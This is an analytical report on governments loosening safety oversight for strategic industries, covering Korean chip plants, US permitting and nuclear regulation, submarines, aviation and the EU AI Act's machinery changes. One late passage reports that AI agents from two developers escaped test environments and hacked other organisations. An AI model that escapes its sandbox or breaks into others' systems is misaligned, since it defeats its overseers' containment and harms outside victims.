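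In August 2019 the National Assembly amended the law on industrial technology. The amendment bars public bodies from disclosing information about national core technology unless doing so would harm neither national security nor the economy. It also bans people from using or disclosing information that contains industrial technology for any purpose except the one they received it for. A lawyer who obtained a report for one worker's compensation claim might therefore break the law by showing it to another sick worker.

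The courts have been more sympathetic to workers than these rules suggest. In 2017 the Supreme Court heard the case of Lee Hee-jin, who fell ill after working at a Samsung display factory. Samsung and the labour ministry had refused to give a lower court records of the working conditions, and the Supreme Court held that such missing evidence should count in the worker's favour (Claims Journal, 2017). In 2021 it upheld a ruling partly in Banolim's favour about reports from the Giheung plant (Choi, *Supreme Court Partially Rules in Favor of Banollim's Lawsuit*).

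In its *Statement on the Associated Press Article of August 10, 2016* (2016), Samsung denied blocking access to chemical information and said it had cooperated fully with the courts and the compensation agency. The concern about competitors is reasonable, because a list of chemicals, quantities and process steps is much more useful to a rival than to a sick worker, who mainly needs to know what was in the air and how much. A government could release measured exposures without naming the exact process, or show the full report to doctors who promised to keep it confidential.

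The 2017 ruling makes secrecy less useful to an employer fighting a compensation claim, but it doesn't help people still working in the plant, who have no case in court. Secrecy also makes hazards harder to find. Suppose a chemical triples the risk of leukaemia for a tenth of a factory's workers. Researchers who know which workers handled it can look for a threefold difference. If they can only compare the whole workforce with outsiders, they are looking for a 20% increase, which a few extra or missing cases could easily hide.

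South Korea's secrecy rules meet the test of a recorded strategic motive, because they restricted access to the reports on the grounds that these contained technology the nation had to protect. They also made oversight weaker than for ordinary factories, whose reports contain nothing on the national list. It is much harder to show that the rules increased harm. Most of the known leukaemia cases involve people who worked in the 1990s and 2000s, so rules from 2018 and 2019 can't have caused them. Before those rules, Samsung relied on ordinary trade secrecy, which any manufacturer could claim. The newer rules may let a current danger last longer, but they also keep secret the exposure records that could show this.

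### The American permitting exemption

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before taking them. The published study gives neighbours information and often grounds for a lawsuit, though the law doesn't make the agency choose the cleanest option. The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $39 billion for chip factories and their suppliers. Since a grant can count as a federal action, a company that accepted the money could face a review it might have avoided by building with its own funds.

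The Semiconductor Industry Association (2024) objected that a grant covering 5% to 15% of a private factory's cost should not make the factory a federal project. Congress largely agreed. Under the *Building Chips in America Act of 2023* (2024), federal aid no longer triggers a review if work on the project had begun by the end of 2024, if the aid is a loan or loan guarantee, or if other aid covers no more than 10% of the cost. The law also exempts many expansions of existing plants from detailed study if they at most double the developed site. A project still needs a review if something other than the aid requires one.

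The strategic motive appears in the summary of Senator Mark Kelly's *Building Chips in America Act* (2024), which promises to bring chip manufacturing back to America while keeping the laws that protect air and water. Supporters of the exemption also had a good legal point. NIST (2023), the agency that runs the subsidy programme, explained that air and water permits apply however a company pays for its plant. If a fab will be worth $5 billion to its owner when it opens, opening a year late costs the owner about $330 million at 7% interest, and the country depends on imports for another year.

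Critics doubted that the reviews were the problem. Representative Frank Pallone argued that the projects already seemed to be on track, according to The Washington Times (2024). Opponents quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Semiconductor Plant Permit Carveouts Stoke Environmental Worries* (2024) warned that communities would have to rely on promises in companies' funding contracts, some of which contained no commitment to best practice. The article also reports that American chipmakers released 3.8 million pounds of toxic chemicals in 2023. That total includes chemicals they recycled or disposed of, and it counts very dangerous substances together with milder ones, so it is a poor measure of the risk to neighbours. Air and water permits limit particular pollutants, but they don't cover a plant's effects on water supply, wetlands, traffic and waste in one public document, as a full review does.

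### Building under the exemption

All but one of the 19 companies with final awards received them after President Biden signed the law in October 2024. *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) concludes that the exemption may speed up construction, but doesn't estimate how much time it saves. It attributes delays mostly to other causes. Samsung and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC waited for federal money, TSMC also lacked skilled workers, and Intel postponed its Ohio fab from 2026 to 2030, citing its business needs and market demand. When demand for AI chips rose, TSMC moved up production at its second Arizona fab by a year.

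Micron's project in Clay, New York, had a full federal review despite the exemption, because the company planned to fill more than 200 acres of wetlands. According to Capital & Main's *Effort to Fast-Track Semiconductor Manufacturing Faces Community Pushback*, the public had 32 business days to comment on about 22,000 pages, including supporting documents, which is almost 700 pages a day. At the groundbreaking in January 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick credited the administration with removing environmental and other obstacles that "tend to get in the way".

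Residents and a workers' group sued hours before the ceremony, arguing that New York had rushed its own review. According to TechSpot's *Lawsuit claims Micron's $100 billion New York chip fab could discharge* (2026), they sued again in July over possible discharges of "forever chemicals", which barely break down in the environment. The lawsuits may use up some of the time the fast review saved.

Regulators have also become more willing to let construction start before an air permit is issued. In September 2025, EPA (2025) concluded that TSMC could build the shell of a new Arizona factory before getting its permit, within certain limits, but left the decision to the county, according to the American Public Power Association (2025). In May 2026 EPA proposed a similar rule for major projects generally, including data centres and energy projects, as Sidley's *EPA Proposal Could Reduce New Source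 Review-Related Delays for Major Construction Projects* (2026) explains. The shell emits nothing, but once it is built, refusing the permit would waste a large investment, so officials may find it harder to refuse. In comments published by the California Attorney General, a group of states objects that the proposal abandons an interpretation of the law that is almost fifty years old. As with the exemptions for chemical plants, a concession to a strategic factory may lead to a looser rule for everyone.

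The NEPA exemption weakens oversight of subsidised fabs compared with other subsidised factories, such as battery plants, whose grants could still trigger a review. Compared with a factory built entirely with private money, a subsidised fab has only lost an extra check that came with federal funding. Nobody has shown that the exemption has increased pollution or injuries. Most of the new fabs have not been running long enough to tell, and without a review there is often no public forecast to compare with the actual effects.

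### Working hours for Korean chip engineers

South Korea limits the working week to 52 hours, including 12 of overtime. Chip companies want an exemption for research staff, whom they expect to work intensively when a new product is due. The ruling party opposed the exemption, so legislators left it out of the Semiconductor Special Act, which passed 199 to 0 on 29 January 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"Semiconductor Special Act" Passes National Assembly Plenary Session*.

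In June, South Korean President Lee Jae Myung announced a plan for industrial zones outside the Seoul region, including an 800 trillion won ($594 billion) chip cluster in the southwest. A ruling-party bill in October would let research staff in the top 3% of earners agree their own hours in writing with their employer. The agreement could also replace the usual rules on breaks, days off and night work, according to *Ruling party introduces chip cluster bill as union opposes labor exemptions* (Jung, 2026). The party then submitted a second version without the labour exemptions. inews24 reports that the wider plan contains more than 320 regulatory concessions, including shorter environmental assessments, and aims to cut the time to develop a chip park from over ten years to five.

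Six business groups called the longer hours essential to compete internationally and promised fair pay and health protections, according to 박 (2026), in *경제6단체 "노동특례 빠진 초광역특구법, 매우 유감"*. Unions fear that an exception for a few well-paid engineers would weaken protection for everyone else. Their fear has some basis, since the bill would also let employers keep workers on fixed-term contracts for four years instead of two.

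Chip companies have hardly used the overtime flexibility they already have. Since March 2025 they have been able to request six months of extra overtime for research staff instead of the usual three, with weeks of up to 64 hours in the first half and 60 in the second. In about 18 months the industry made 62 overtime applications, only four of them for the longer period, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Calls for Semiconductor Rule Relaxation, but Only 4 Applications Filed* (2026). Research staff with approval for extra overtime averaged 49.9 hours a week at Samsung and 46.3 at its competitor SK hynix. But averages can hide exhausting periods. An engineer who worked 60 hours every third week and 45 in the others would average 50. Companies may also avoid applying because they need both official approval and their employees' consent.

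Four competing bills for the zones were still stalled in the National Assembly as of 23 November 2026, according to Lim (2026), *Why labor disputes are stalling Korea's regional industrial ambitions*, so the broad exemption remains a proposal. The six-month overtime permit is already in force and sets weaker limits for chip research than the usual rule, but it has drawn so few applications that it has probably made little difference to how long engineers work.

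## Strategic industries that became safer, and what set them apart

Bhopal, the Liberty ships and Samsung's chip plants became well known because people got hurt, so they can't show how often governments neglect safety in strategic industries. Suppose half of all industries have weak oversight, whether or not they are strategic. A researcher who studied only disasters in strategic industries would find weak oversight nearly every time, and might wrongly conclude that strategic importance had caused it. Strategic industries that became strict about safety are a useful check on that conclusion. Three American ones (nuclear submarines, nuclear power and airliners) mattered to the state at least as much as pesticides or memory chips.

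### The *Thresher* and SUBSAFE

On 10 April 1963 the American nuclear submarine *Thresher* sank during a deep test dive in the Atlantic, killing all 129 people aboard. Nobody knows the exact cause, but Sullivan (2003) gave Congress the Navy's best reconstruction in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*. A pipe joint probably failed and flooded the engine room. Salt water short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down and the submarine lost propulsion. The crew tried to blow the water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but moisture in the air apparently froze and blocked the pipes.

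The Navy had missed a warning during the *Thresher*'s last overhaul. Inspectors tried a new ultrasonic test on 145 of the submarine's roughly 3,000 silver-brazed joints, on condition that the work did not delay the ship. About 14% of those tested were substandard, which implies more than 400 bad joints in the whole submarine. The Navy had put the schedule ahead of safety on one of its most advanced weapons, and it later called its quality checks at the time "inadequate", according to The Day's *Every day, we work to make sure that it does not happen* (2013).

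Within two months the Navy created SUBSAFE, a certification programme that covers only the parts that keep water out or bring a flooding submarine back to the surface. For each piece of critical work, the yard must record the material, the tests and the signature of the person responsible. Without that record the part fails certification, even if the weld is good. Auditors check a sample of the records and equipment before sea trials, and they also audit the shipyards, the design offices and Navy headquarters. Whenever anyone opens a certified system for repair, the record-keeping starts again for that part.

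Three separate offices take part in each certification. A programme manager is responsible for cost and schedule, an engineering office sets the technical requirements and decides on exceptions, and a safety office runs the audits. Each can stop the process until someone resolves a problem, so a programme manager who is behind schedule can't waive a rule alone.

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, about one every three years. In the next forty years it lost one, the *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968 with 99 men. The *Scorpion* was not SUBSAFE-certified, and the Navy had postponed some of the necessary work, although Sullivan believes the programme would not have saved it. As of 2013, the Navy had never lost a certified submarine.

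The comparison with 1915 overstates SUBSAFE's effect, because it includes primitive boats from the First World War. Between 1945 and the loss of the *Thresher*, the Navy lost only two other submarines, one to a battery fire and one in a collision. Even at that lower rate, it would have lost about seven in the next forty years. Better designs and training probably account for some of the improvement, since SUBSAFE doesn't cover fires or collisions.

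The programme also weakened over time. The Navy ordered a full evaluation in 1984 and set up an independent safety office in September 1985, whose audits found lapses. A senior review, which became more urgent after the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in January 1986, then concluded that years of success had made people complacent and that they had begun to treat standards as goals rather than requirements.

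In the motor example, the public bears the harm and the country keeps the motor. When a submarine floods, the Navy loses the submarine as well as the crew, so a strict safety rule also protects the strategic asset. The Navy was less careful where no ship was at stake. In 1964, a year after the *Thresher* sank, Marr described asbestosis among insulation workers at a naval shipyard.

### One agency to promote and regulate nuclear power

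Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, trace the urgency of developing it mainly to the Cold War, since forecasts showed no immediate need for the electricity. A member of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had already warned of a "nuclear power race" with the Soviet Union. The AEC, which also made nuclear weapons, had to promote the new industry and protect the public from it.

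In 1956 a group of utilities applied to build an advanced type of reactor within 30 miles of Detroit. The Atomic Energy Commission's outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, had too little information to conclude that it could run there without endangering the public. The commissioners still approved construction, three to one, on condition that the group settle these doubts before starting the reactor. Commissioner Harold Vance admitted, "We are doing something that we ordinarily would not do," and explained that waiting might delay a very important programme.

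This case comes closer than most to passing all three tests for tolerance. The Cold War motive is documented, and Vance himself described the treatment as unusually lenient. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966. However, Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues (2026) note in *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* that no radiation escaped, and a longer review might not have caught the fault.

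Reactor builders also worried about liability. Private insurers would cover at most $60 million per reactor, and General Electric threatened to stop work on a plant in Illinois unless the government helped. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of government cover and capped total liability at $560 million. Senator Clinton Anderson picked the $500 million rather arbitrarily, because nobody could reliably estimate the damage from an accident. If an accident had done $2 billion of damage, victims would have received 28 cents on the dollar unless Congress voted for more.

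Anderson used the same bill to tighten oversight. It made the AEC publish its safety advisers' reports on licence applications and hold public hearings. The agency accepted these requirements because it wanted the insurance. Congress later made reactor owners share the cost of a major accident at any plant, which gave each owner a financial interest in how carefully the others ran their plants. By 2002 their combined obligation was over $9 billion, or $80 million to $90 million per reactor, according to testimony to the U.S. Senate.

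The AEC continued to put development first. It moved money from safety research on ordinary reactors to work on a more advanced type. In small-scale tests in 1970 and 1971, about 90% of the emergency cooling water escaped through a break in the system without reaching the model core. The model differed greatly from a real reactor, but the AEC tried to keep the results from the public and even from its oversight committee in Congress. After the news got out, the AEC had to hold 135 days of hearings on emergency cooling.

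In October 1974 Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety and opened in January 1975, while another agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy, took over promotion (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*). Critics of nuclear power wanted an independent regulator, but President Nixon had asked for the NRC during the oil crisis so that it could license reactors faster.

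### Inspection after Three Mile Island

Separation did not make the regulator strict at once. In March 1979, about half of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission found that the NRC had put licensing ahead of safety and that some of its offices still had the AEC's promotional outlook. The accident released very little radiation, and two decades of health studies found no increase in cancer attributable to it. But about 144,000 people left their homes, and in one survey, opponents of new reactors outnumbered supporters for the first time.

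The NRC then stationed at least two inspectors at every plant, toughened operator training, and issued eight times as many fines in 1987 as in 1978. Some of this strictness was misdirected. In a 1994 study that utilities commissioned, 41% of the plant employees surveyed reported that the NRC had retaliated when they did not comply with its requests. In 2000 the NRC began to base its response to each problem on how much the problem affected safety. The industry praised the change, and so did a former director of nuclear safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the industry.

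After the accident, utilities also set up their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They had recognised that one company's failure affects all nuclear utilities, according to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*. INPO sends teams that include engineers from other companies to inspect each plant. According to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, INPO takes unresolved problems as far as a company's board, and a poor rating can affect the plant's insurance. Some members challenged INPO in its first five years, and the industry responded by giving it more authority.

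Average output at American reactors rose from around 60% of the maximum in the 1980s to above 90% by 2000. This measures reliability rather than accident risk, though a plant that seldom breaks down is probably safer. In World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, the head of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations reports improvement in essentially every measure of safety. He was judging his own organisation, though, and its plant reports are confidential. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* instead gives much of the credit to protesters, who learned enough engineering and law to challenge individual plants.

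### The nuclear reforms of 2025 and 2026

The United States is now loosening nuclear oversight, and sovereignty is one of its stated reasons. In the White House's *Executive Order 14300* (2025), President Trump wrote that nuclear energy "can liberate America from dependence on geopolitical rivals" and supply power for AI. The order requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to revise all its rules and to decide on licenses for new reactors within 18 months, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025).

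An October 2026 rule from the NRC lets companies seeking a commercial licence rely on earlier safety authorisations by the Energy Department or the military. The Energy Department inherited the AEC's promotional role, so the rule partly reconnects promotion and regulation, which Congress separated in 1974. In November the NRC also limited its advisory committee, which had objected to the Detroit reactor, to novel and safety-significant issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

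The committee's chairman supports that change. Longstreth and colleagues had recommended something similar because the committee was spending a lot of time on familiar designs, but they warn that sweeping reform could damage public confidence in the NRC's independence. The reforms clearly meet the motive test. It is less clear whether they amount to tolerance, because reactors still face much closer checks than most other power plants, and it is too early to tell whether the danger has risen.

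### Aviation and the Boeing 737 MAX

Airlines needed safety to attract customers. There were 18 airliner crashes in 1955, and only about a fifth of the public was willing to fly, according to the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*. Pilots also had an interest in safety because they faced the same danger as their passengers.

In 1958 Congress created the agency that became the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and told it to promote civil aviation as well as keep it safe. Flying became far safer anyway. The MIT professor Arnold Barnett estimates that a passenger's chance of dying on a flight, worldwide, fell from about one in 350,000 between 1968 and 1977 to about one in 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. Much of the improvement came before 1996, when Congress made safety the FAA's highest priority after a ValuJet crash killed 110 people. The agency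 still has a duty to encourage aviation.

Aviation safety regressed with the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA has long let manufacturers' employees do some of its certification work, partly because it has too few engineers of its own. It delegated most of the MAX's certification plans to Boeing. Boeing had added software that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor's reading, then made it more powerful during development without fully informing the FAA. Faulty readings triggered the software on flights in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

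After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the software. The agency warned pilots but let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. China grounded the MAX one day after the second crash and the European Union two days after, while the FAA waited until the third day, 13 March. Foreign authorities had relied heavily on American certification, but this time the European regulator did its own review of the redesigned plane and approved it two months after the FAA did.

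Oversight of the Boeing 737 MAX was weak and the harm was severe, but the case probably doesn't count as strategic tolerance. Boeing's motive was commercial, since it was hurrying to compete with its European rival Airbus, and the FAA also delegated certification work to other aircraft makers. Congress tightened control over delegation in December 2020. The FAA had already taken back the final safety sign-off for each new MAX, but in September 2025 it began letting Boeing do some of these checks again.

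### Comparing the industries

The table compares these industries with the earlier cases. It lists the Liberty ships' hulls separately from shipyard asbestos because the government treated the two dangers very differently.

| Industry | Form of tolerance | Who was harmed | How soon harm showed | Regulator separate from promoter? | Did foreign buyers demand certification? | What ended the tolerance |
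|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US submarines | Inspections that could not delay the ship | Crew | Within minutes | No, but an independent safety office inside the Navy from 1985 | No | Loss of the *Thresher* |
| US nuclear power | Lenient permit, liability cap, secrecy | Few proven victims | Within hours for a meltdown, decades for cancer | Not until 1975 | Sometimes; many wanted a design licensed at home | Public distrust, then Three Mile Island |
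| US airliners | Certification by the manufacturer's staff | Passengers and crew | Within minutes | No, though safety came first from 1996 | Yes, through their own regulators | Two crashes and foreign groundings |
| US chemicals | Exemption of existing products | Workers and neighbours | Often decades | Yes | Rarely before the EU's 2007 law | State laws and the 2016 reform |
| Liberty ship hulls | Untested methods, lax inspection | Crew | Weeks to years | Partly | No | Fractures and wartime repairs |
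| Shipyard asbestos | Poor control of dust | Yard workers | Years to decades | No | No | Lawsuits and the 1971 exposure limit |
| South Korean chips | Secret exposure records | Plant workers | Months for miscarriages, years for cancers | Yes, but the trade ministry could restrict records | For the chips, rarely for working conditions | Only partly over, through court rulings and a settlement |

Governments became strict fastest when an accident destroyed something they or the industry needed. A sunken submarine, a cracked hull and a ruined reactor are expensive losses, while a chip factory can keep making good chips after its workers fall ill. Governments also became strict sooner where one company's accident hurt its competitors. A meltdown anywhere threatens every nuclear utility, and a crash can frighten passengers away from other airlines, but a leukaemia case at Samsung doesn't reduce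 other chipmakers' sales.

Separating the body that regulates an industry from the one that promotes it seems to matter less than giving someone the power to stop production. The American chemicals regulator was separate but had little power to take existing products off the market. The Navy kept everything in one organisation but let its safety office block a submarine. Foreign certification helped with the 737 MAX, but submarines became safer without any foreign buyers.

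### Cases that fit badly

Soviet submarines were as valuable to their government as American ones, and their sinkings were just as sudden. Still, the Soviet and Russian navies lost several nuclear submarines in accidents after 1963, including the *Kursk*, which sank in 2000 with the loss of all 118 men aboard. Losing a strategic asset evidently doesn't guarantee reform. In this case, secrecy may have made it easier to hide what had gone wrong.

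France fits badly too. It built most of its reactors after the 1973 oil crisis to reduce its dependence on imported fuel. Its nuclear regulator did not become fully independent until 2006, yet France has had no accident on the scale of Three Mile Island. In Japan, the nuclear regulator sat inside the ministry that promoted the industry until after the Fukushima disaster of 2011. A researcher could draw opposite conclusions from the two countries about whether it is essential to separate regulation from promotion.

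Seven cases are too few to prove a cause. The table compares them on five characteristics that might explain how quickly a government became strict. If all five were irrelevant and coin tosses had decided which industries had them, there would still be a roughly even chance that at least one would match the outcome, in one direction or the other, in at least six of the seven cases.

A sample of famous successes and famous disasters also leaves out industries that attracted little attention because they were neither very safe nor very dangerous. A fairer study would start from a list that a government drew up before anyone knew the results, such as the ten sectors in Made in China 2025. It would then compare oversight and injuries in each sector with those in similar sectors that narrowly missed the list.

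## The European Union: industrial machinery and the AI Act

In July 2026 the European Union (EU) took industrial machinery out of most of the AI Act, its main AI law, but left similar products such as lifts under it. Researchers can therefore compare the two groups before anyone knows how many people will get hurt, which they can't do with famous disasters. The change came in the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 but takes effect in stages.

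### What the AI Act would have required

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, which are those that can seriously harm health, safety or rights. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as choosing between job applicants, or because a product's safety depends on it. AI in a machine belonged to the second group if it was a safety component and the law required an outside body to assess the machine.

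Suppose a manufacturer sells a forklift with an AI system that recognises people in its path and brakes. The original Act would have required the manufacturer to work out how the system could fail and reduce those risks, check the training images for gaps, protect the system against hackers, and state its tested accuracy in the instructions. The manufacturer would also have had to design the system so that the driver could understand its limits and override it.

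Other duties continued after the sale. The brake had to log events automatically, and the manufacturer had to keep the logs it controlled for at least six months. The manufacturer also needed a quality management system and a plan for monitoring the brake in use. It had to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. The warehouse's duties included assigning trained people to oversee the system and telling workers about it in advance.

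The duty to check training data matters because a high average accuracy can hide a dangerous weakness. Suppose the brake recognises 99.5% of standing people but only 90% of crouching people, who make up 2% of encounters. Its overall accuracy is still 99.3%, but crouching people account for 29% of the misses.

### From complaint to law

Machinery also has its own safety law, the Machinery Regulation of 2023, which replaces an older directive in January 2027. Industry objected to following both this law and the AI Act. In June 2025, the German digital industry association Bitkom (2025) asked the EU to move the AI Act's high-risk duties for all regulated products, from machines to medical devices, into the laws for each sector. In March 2026, business groups complained of a "double or even triple layer of regulation" in ERT's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus*.

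The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, had proposed the Omnibus in November 2025. The proposal's title, as given in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), mentions amendments to the AI Act and an aviation law, but not to the Machinery Regulation. Lawmakers seem to have added the machinery change during the negotiations.

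Chancellor Merz backed this demand at the Hannover Messe trade fair in April 2026, arguing that the planners in Brussels hadn't anticipated how widely people would use AI, as heise online reports. Many business owners at the fair had appealed to him to stop new regulation, according to Hannover Messe. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on the machinery change less than three weeks later. The speech may have helped, but industry had been asking for such a change for almost a year.

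Parliament approved the law on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. It entered into force on 27 July.

### What changed in July 2026

The AI Act has two lists of regulated products. Its high-risk duties apply directly to AI in products on the first list, which includes lifts, toys and medical devices. Products on the second list, such as cars and aircraft, have their own laws, which the EU is supposed to bring into line with the AI Act. The Omnibus moved machinery from the first list to the second.

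The Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers from Parliament and the member states. These rules must reflect the AI Act's duties on risk management, data, logs, human oversight, accuracy, quality management, monitoring and incident reports. They must provide a level of protection "consistent with" the AI Act and apply by 2 August 2028.

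The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties that stay in the AI Act:

| AI system | Original start | New start | Source of the duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | AI Act |
| Safety components in lifts, toys and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | AI Act |
| Safety components in machinery | 2 August 2027 | By 2 August 2028 | Delegated acts still to come |

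Lawmakers justified the delay mainly by citing the lack of finished technical standards and of national authorities to enforce the duties. Without a standard, a company has to decide how much testing is enough, and may get it wrong.

Some effects of the delay could be permanent. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the duties begin, it can keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Postponing the start lets more models qualify for this exemption. It also gives companies a reason to rush out a first unit and then avoid improving the design, much as American chemical law favoured old products over safer new ones. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. The delegated acts determine whether existing machine models get similar treatment.

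The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component. AI that only assists users, improves performance or checks quality no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger people. The forklift's brake should still count, because its purpose is to prevent collisions. But a manufacturer might market a similar system as driver assistance and argue that a failure is harmless because the driver can always brake. An inspector would then have to judge how much drivers rely on it.

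### The forklift before and after

Suppose the forklift goes on sale in September 2027. The original Act would already have required the manufacturer to meet all the high-risk duties, but under the Omnibus the manufacturer has to follow only the Machinery Regulation until the delegated acts apply.

The Machinery Regulation still requires the manufacturer to assess the forklift's risks, make its controls reliable and protect them against tampering. The manufacturer must also act if it learns that the machine is dangerous. Under the regulation's rules for machine learning, an outside body must check safety components with "self-evolving behaviour", and some of these systems must record their safety decisions. It is less clear whether these rules cover a brake whose software stops learning before the brake leaves the factory.

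Until August 2028, the manufacturer therefore has no specific duty to check whether its training images include crouching workers or to publish the brake's accuracy, though it may do so anyway. The lawyers Ahmadi and Haas (2026) advise manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards and to consider the state of science and technology, partly to avoid liability.

Ståhl and Romani (2026) warn in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* that if the brake fails to recognise a worker and the driver stops just in time, there might be no record to explain the failure. The original Act would have required a log, but the manufacturer would not have had to report the near miss, because nobody was hurt. The manufacturer's own monitoring might have caught the pattern if several warehouses had similar near misses.

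After August 2028, a new forklift model should have much the same safeguards as under the original Act, if the Commission transfers them faithfully and on time.

### Compliance costs and the trade unions' warning

Estimates of what the AI Act costs a machine builder are much lower than the industry's figures. ERT's statement cites about €500 billion a year, but that covers all regulation across the EU economy. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Together, these costs are about 5% to 9% of the system's value. The Commission's estimates predate the final Act and may be too low.

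Fixed costs matter more for small manufacturers. A study for the Commission put the cost of setting up a new quality management system at €193,000 to €330,000. At the higher figure, a company that sells 5,000 forklifts pays €66 per forklift, while one that sells 50 specialised machines pays €6,600 per machine. Many machine builders already have a quality system that they could extend for much less.

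It is also unclear how much the AI Act duplicated machinery law. One recital in the Omnibus's preamble, which explains the reasons for the law, describes the AI Act as complementing product laws "without duplicating them", but another justifies the machinery change by saying that the two laws "might lead to overlaps". The AI Act already let companies include its risk and quality checks in their existing procedures. They might still have had to satisfy two sets of officials with different interpretations, so the complaint about duplication had some merit.

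Supporters of the change stress that the safeguards will return. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, a guide to the text, describes the protection as moved rather than dropped. Ståhl and Romani, who write for the European Trade Union Confederation, answer that nobody yet knows how much of it the Commission will transfer. Meanwhile, manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act to show that their machines comply, but the unions point out that a standard can't create a duty that isn't in the law.

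Under the change, workers lose one year of protection if the Commission meets its deadline, because the original duties for machinery would not have begun until August 2027. The same loss applies to lifts and toys. The unions overstate it when they call the wait a two-year limbo. Ståhl and Romani also write that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations. This is true of data quality, for example, but the regulation does have rules on self-evolving systems.

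The unions have a stronger case about what happens if the Commission is late. The AI duties for lifts will begin automatically in August 2028, but those for machinery won't exist until the Commission writes them. Parliament and the member states then have two months to object, which they can extend to four. To be sure of meeting the deadline, the Commission would have to adopt the rules by about the start of April 2028.

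The transfer may also be incomplete. The duties that the Commission must reflect do not include those of employers who use the machines, such as the duty to tell workers about the AI in advance. Other EU law already requires employers to train workers and consult them about new technology, so this loss is probably small. The AI Act's fines for high-risk systems, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, no longer apply to machinery. Each member state sets its own penalties under the Machinery Regulation, and some may be much lower.

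The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks both the hopes and the fears about the Omnibus are exaggerated. In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She thinks the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that postponing its duties doesn't clarify them. A company that couldn't comply because a standard was missing may still be waiting for it when the new deadline arrives. Few bodies are qualified to assess products under several laws at once, too.

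Raposo's criticism fits the new dates well, but she doesn't discuss the machinery change, which altered both who writes the duties and when they begin. If she is right about the rest, Europe may have delayed protection without giving its companies much certainty in return.

### Stricter rules and enforcement elsewhere

The Omnibus also made some rules stricter. Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned AI systems designed to make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that can readily produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. Raposo, otherwise a critic of the Omnibus, thinks it closes a gap.

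The Commission's AI Office also gained the power to supervise most AI systems built by the developer of the underlying general-purpose model, along with AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. It can inspect offices, order companies to give it access to their systems and impose daily penalties on those that refuse. But its powers over systems built on general-purpose models exclude AI in machines, lifts and other regulated products. National authorities therefore remain responsible for robots that run on their manufacturer's own general-purpose model.

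The Commission has also been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. The first major cases may involve OpenAI and Anthropic, two American developers of frontier models. AI agents from both companies got out of test environments and hacked other organisations. The Commission asked both companies for information in October. Formal investigations could begin in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

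The EU may not have a strong case, because the AI Act exempts research and the incidents happened during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as failures to assess risk properly.

The EU's rules for general-purpose models bind European developers such as Mistral as well as American ones, and the Commission wrote to these two companies after their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. The EU's recent actions look a bit like an attempt to protect home industry by being strict with American AI developers and lenient with European machine builders, but evidence of favouritism would require the Commission to have treated a European developer more gently after a similar incident.

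### The industrial AI blueprint

Officials tied industrial AI to sovereignty much more openly four months after the Omnibus took effect. On 30 November 2026, Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's special envoy for industrial AI, presented a draft strategy to its president, Ursula von der Leyen. It warns that unless Europe has its own AI for robots, its factories will "run on models and platforms developed outside of Europe" (Bracy, *The EU's push to lead in AI robotics gains steam*).

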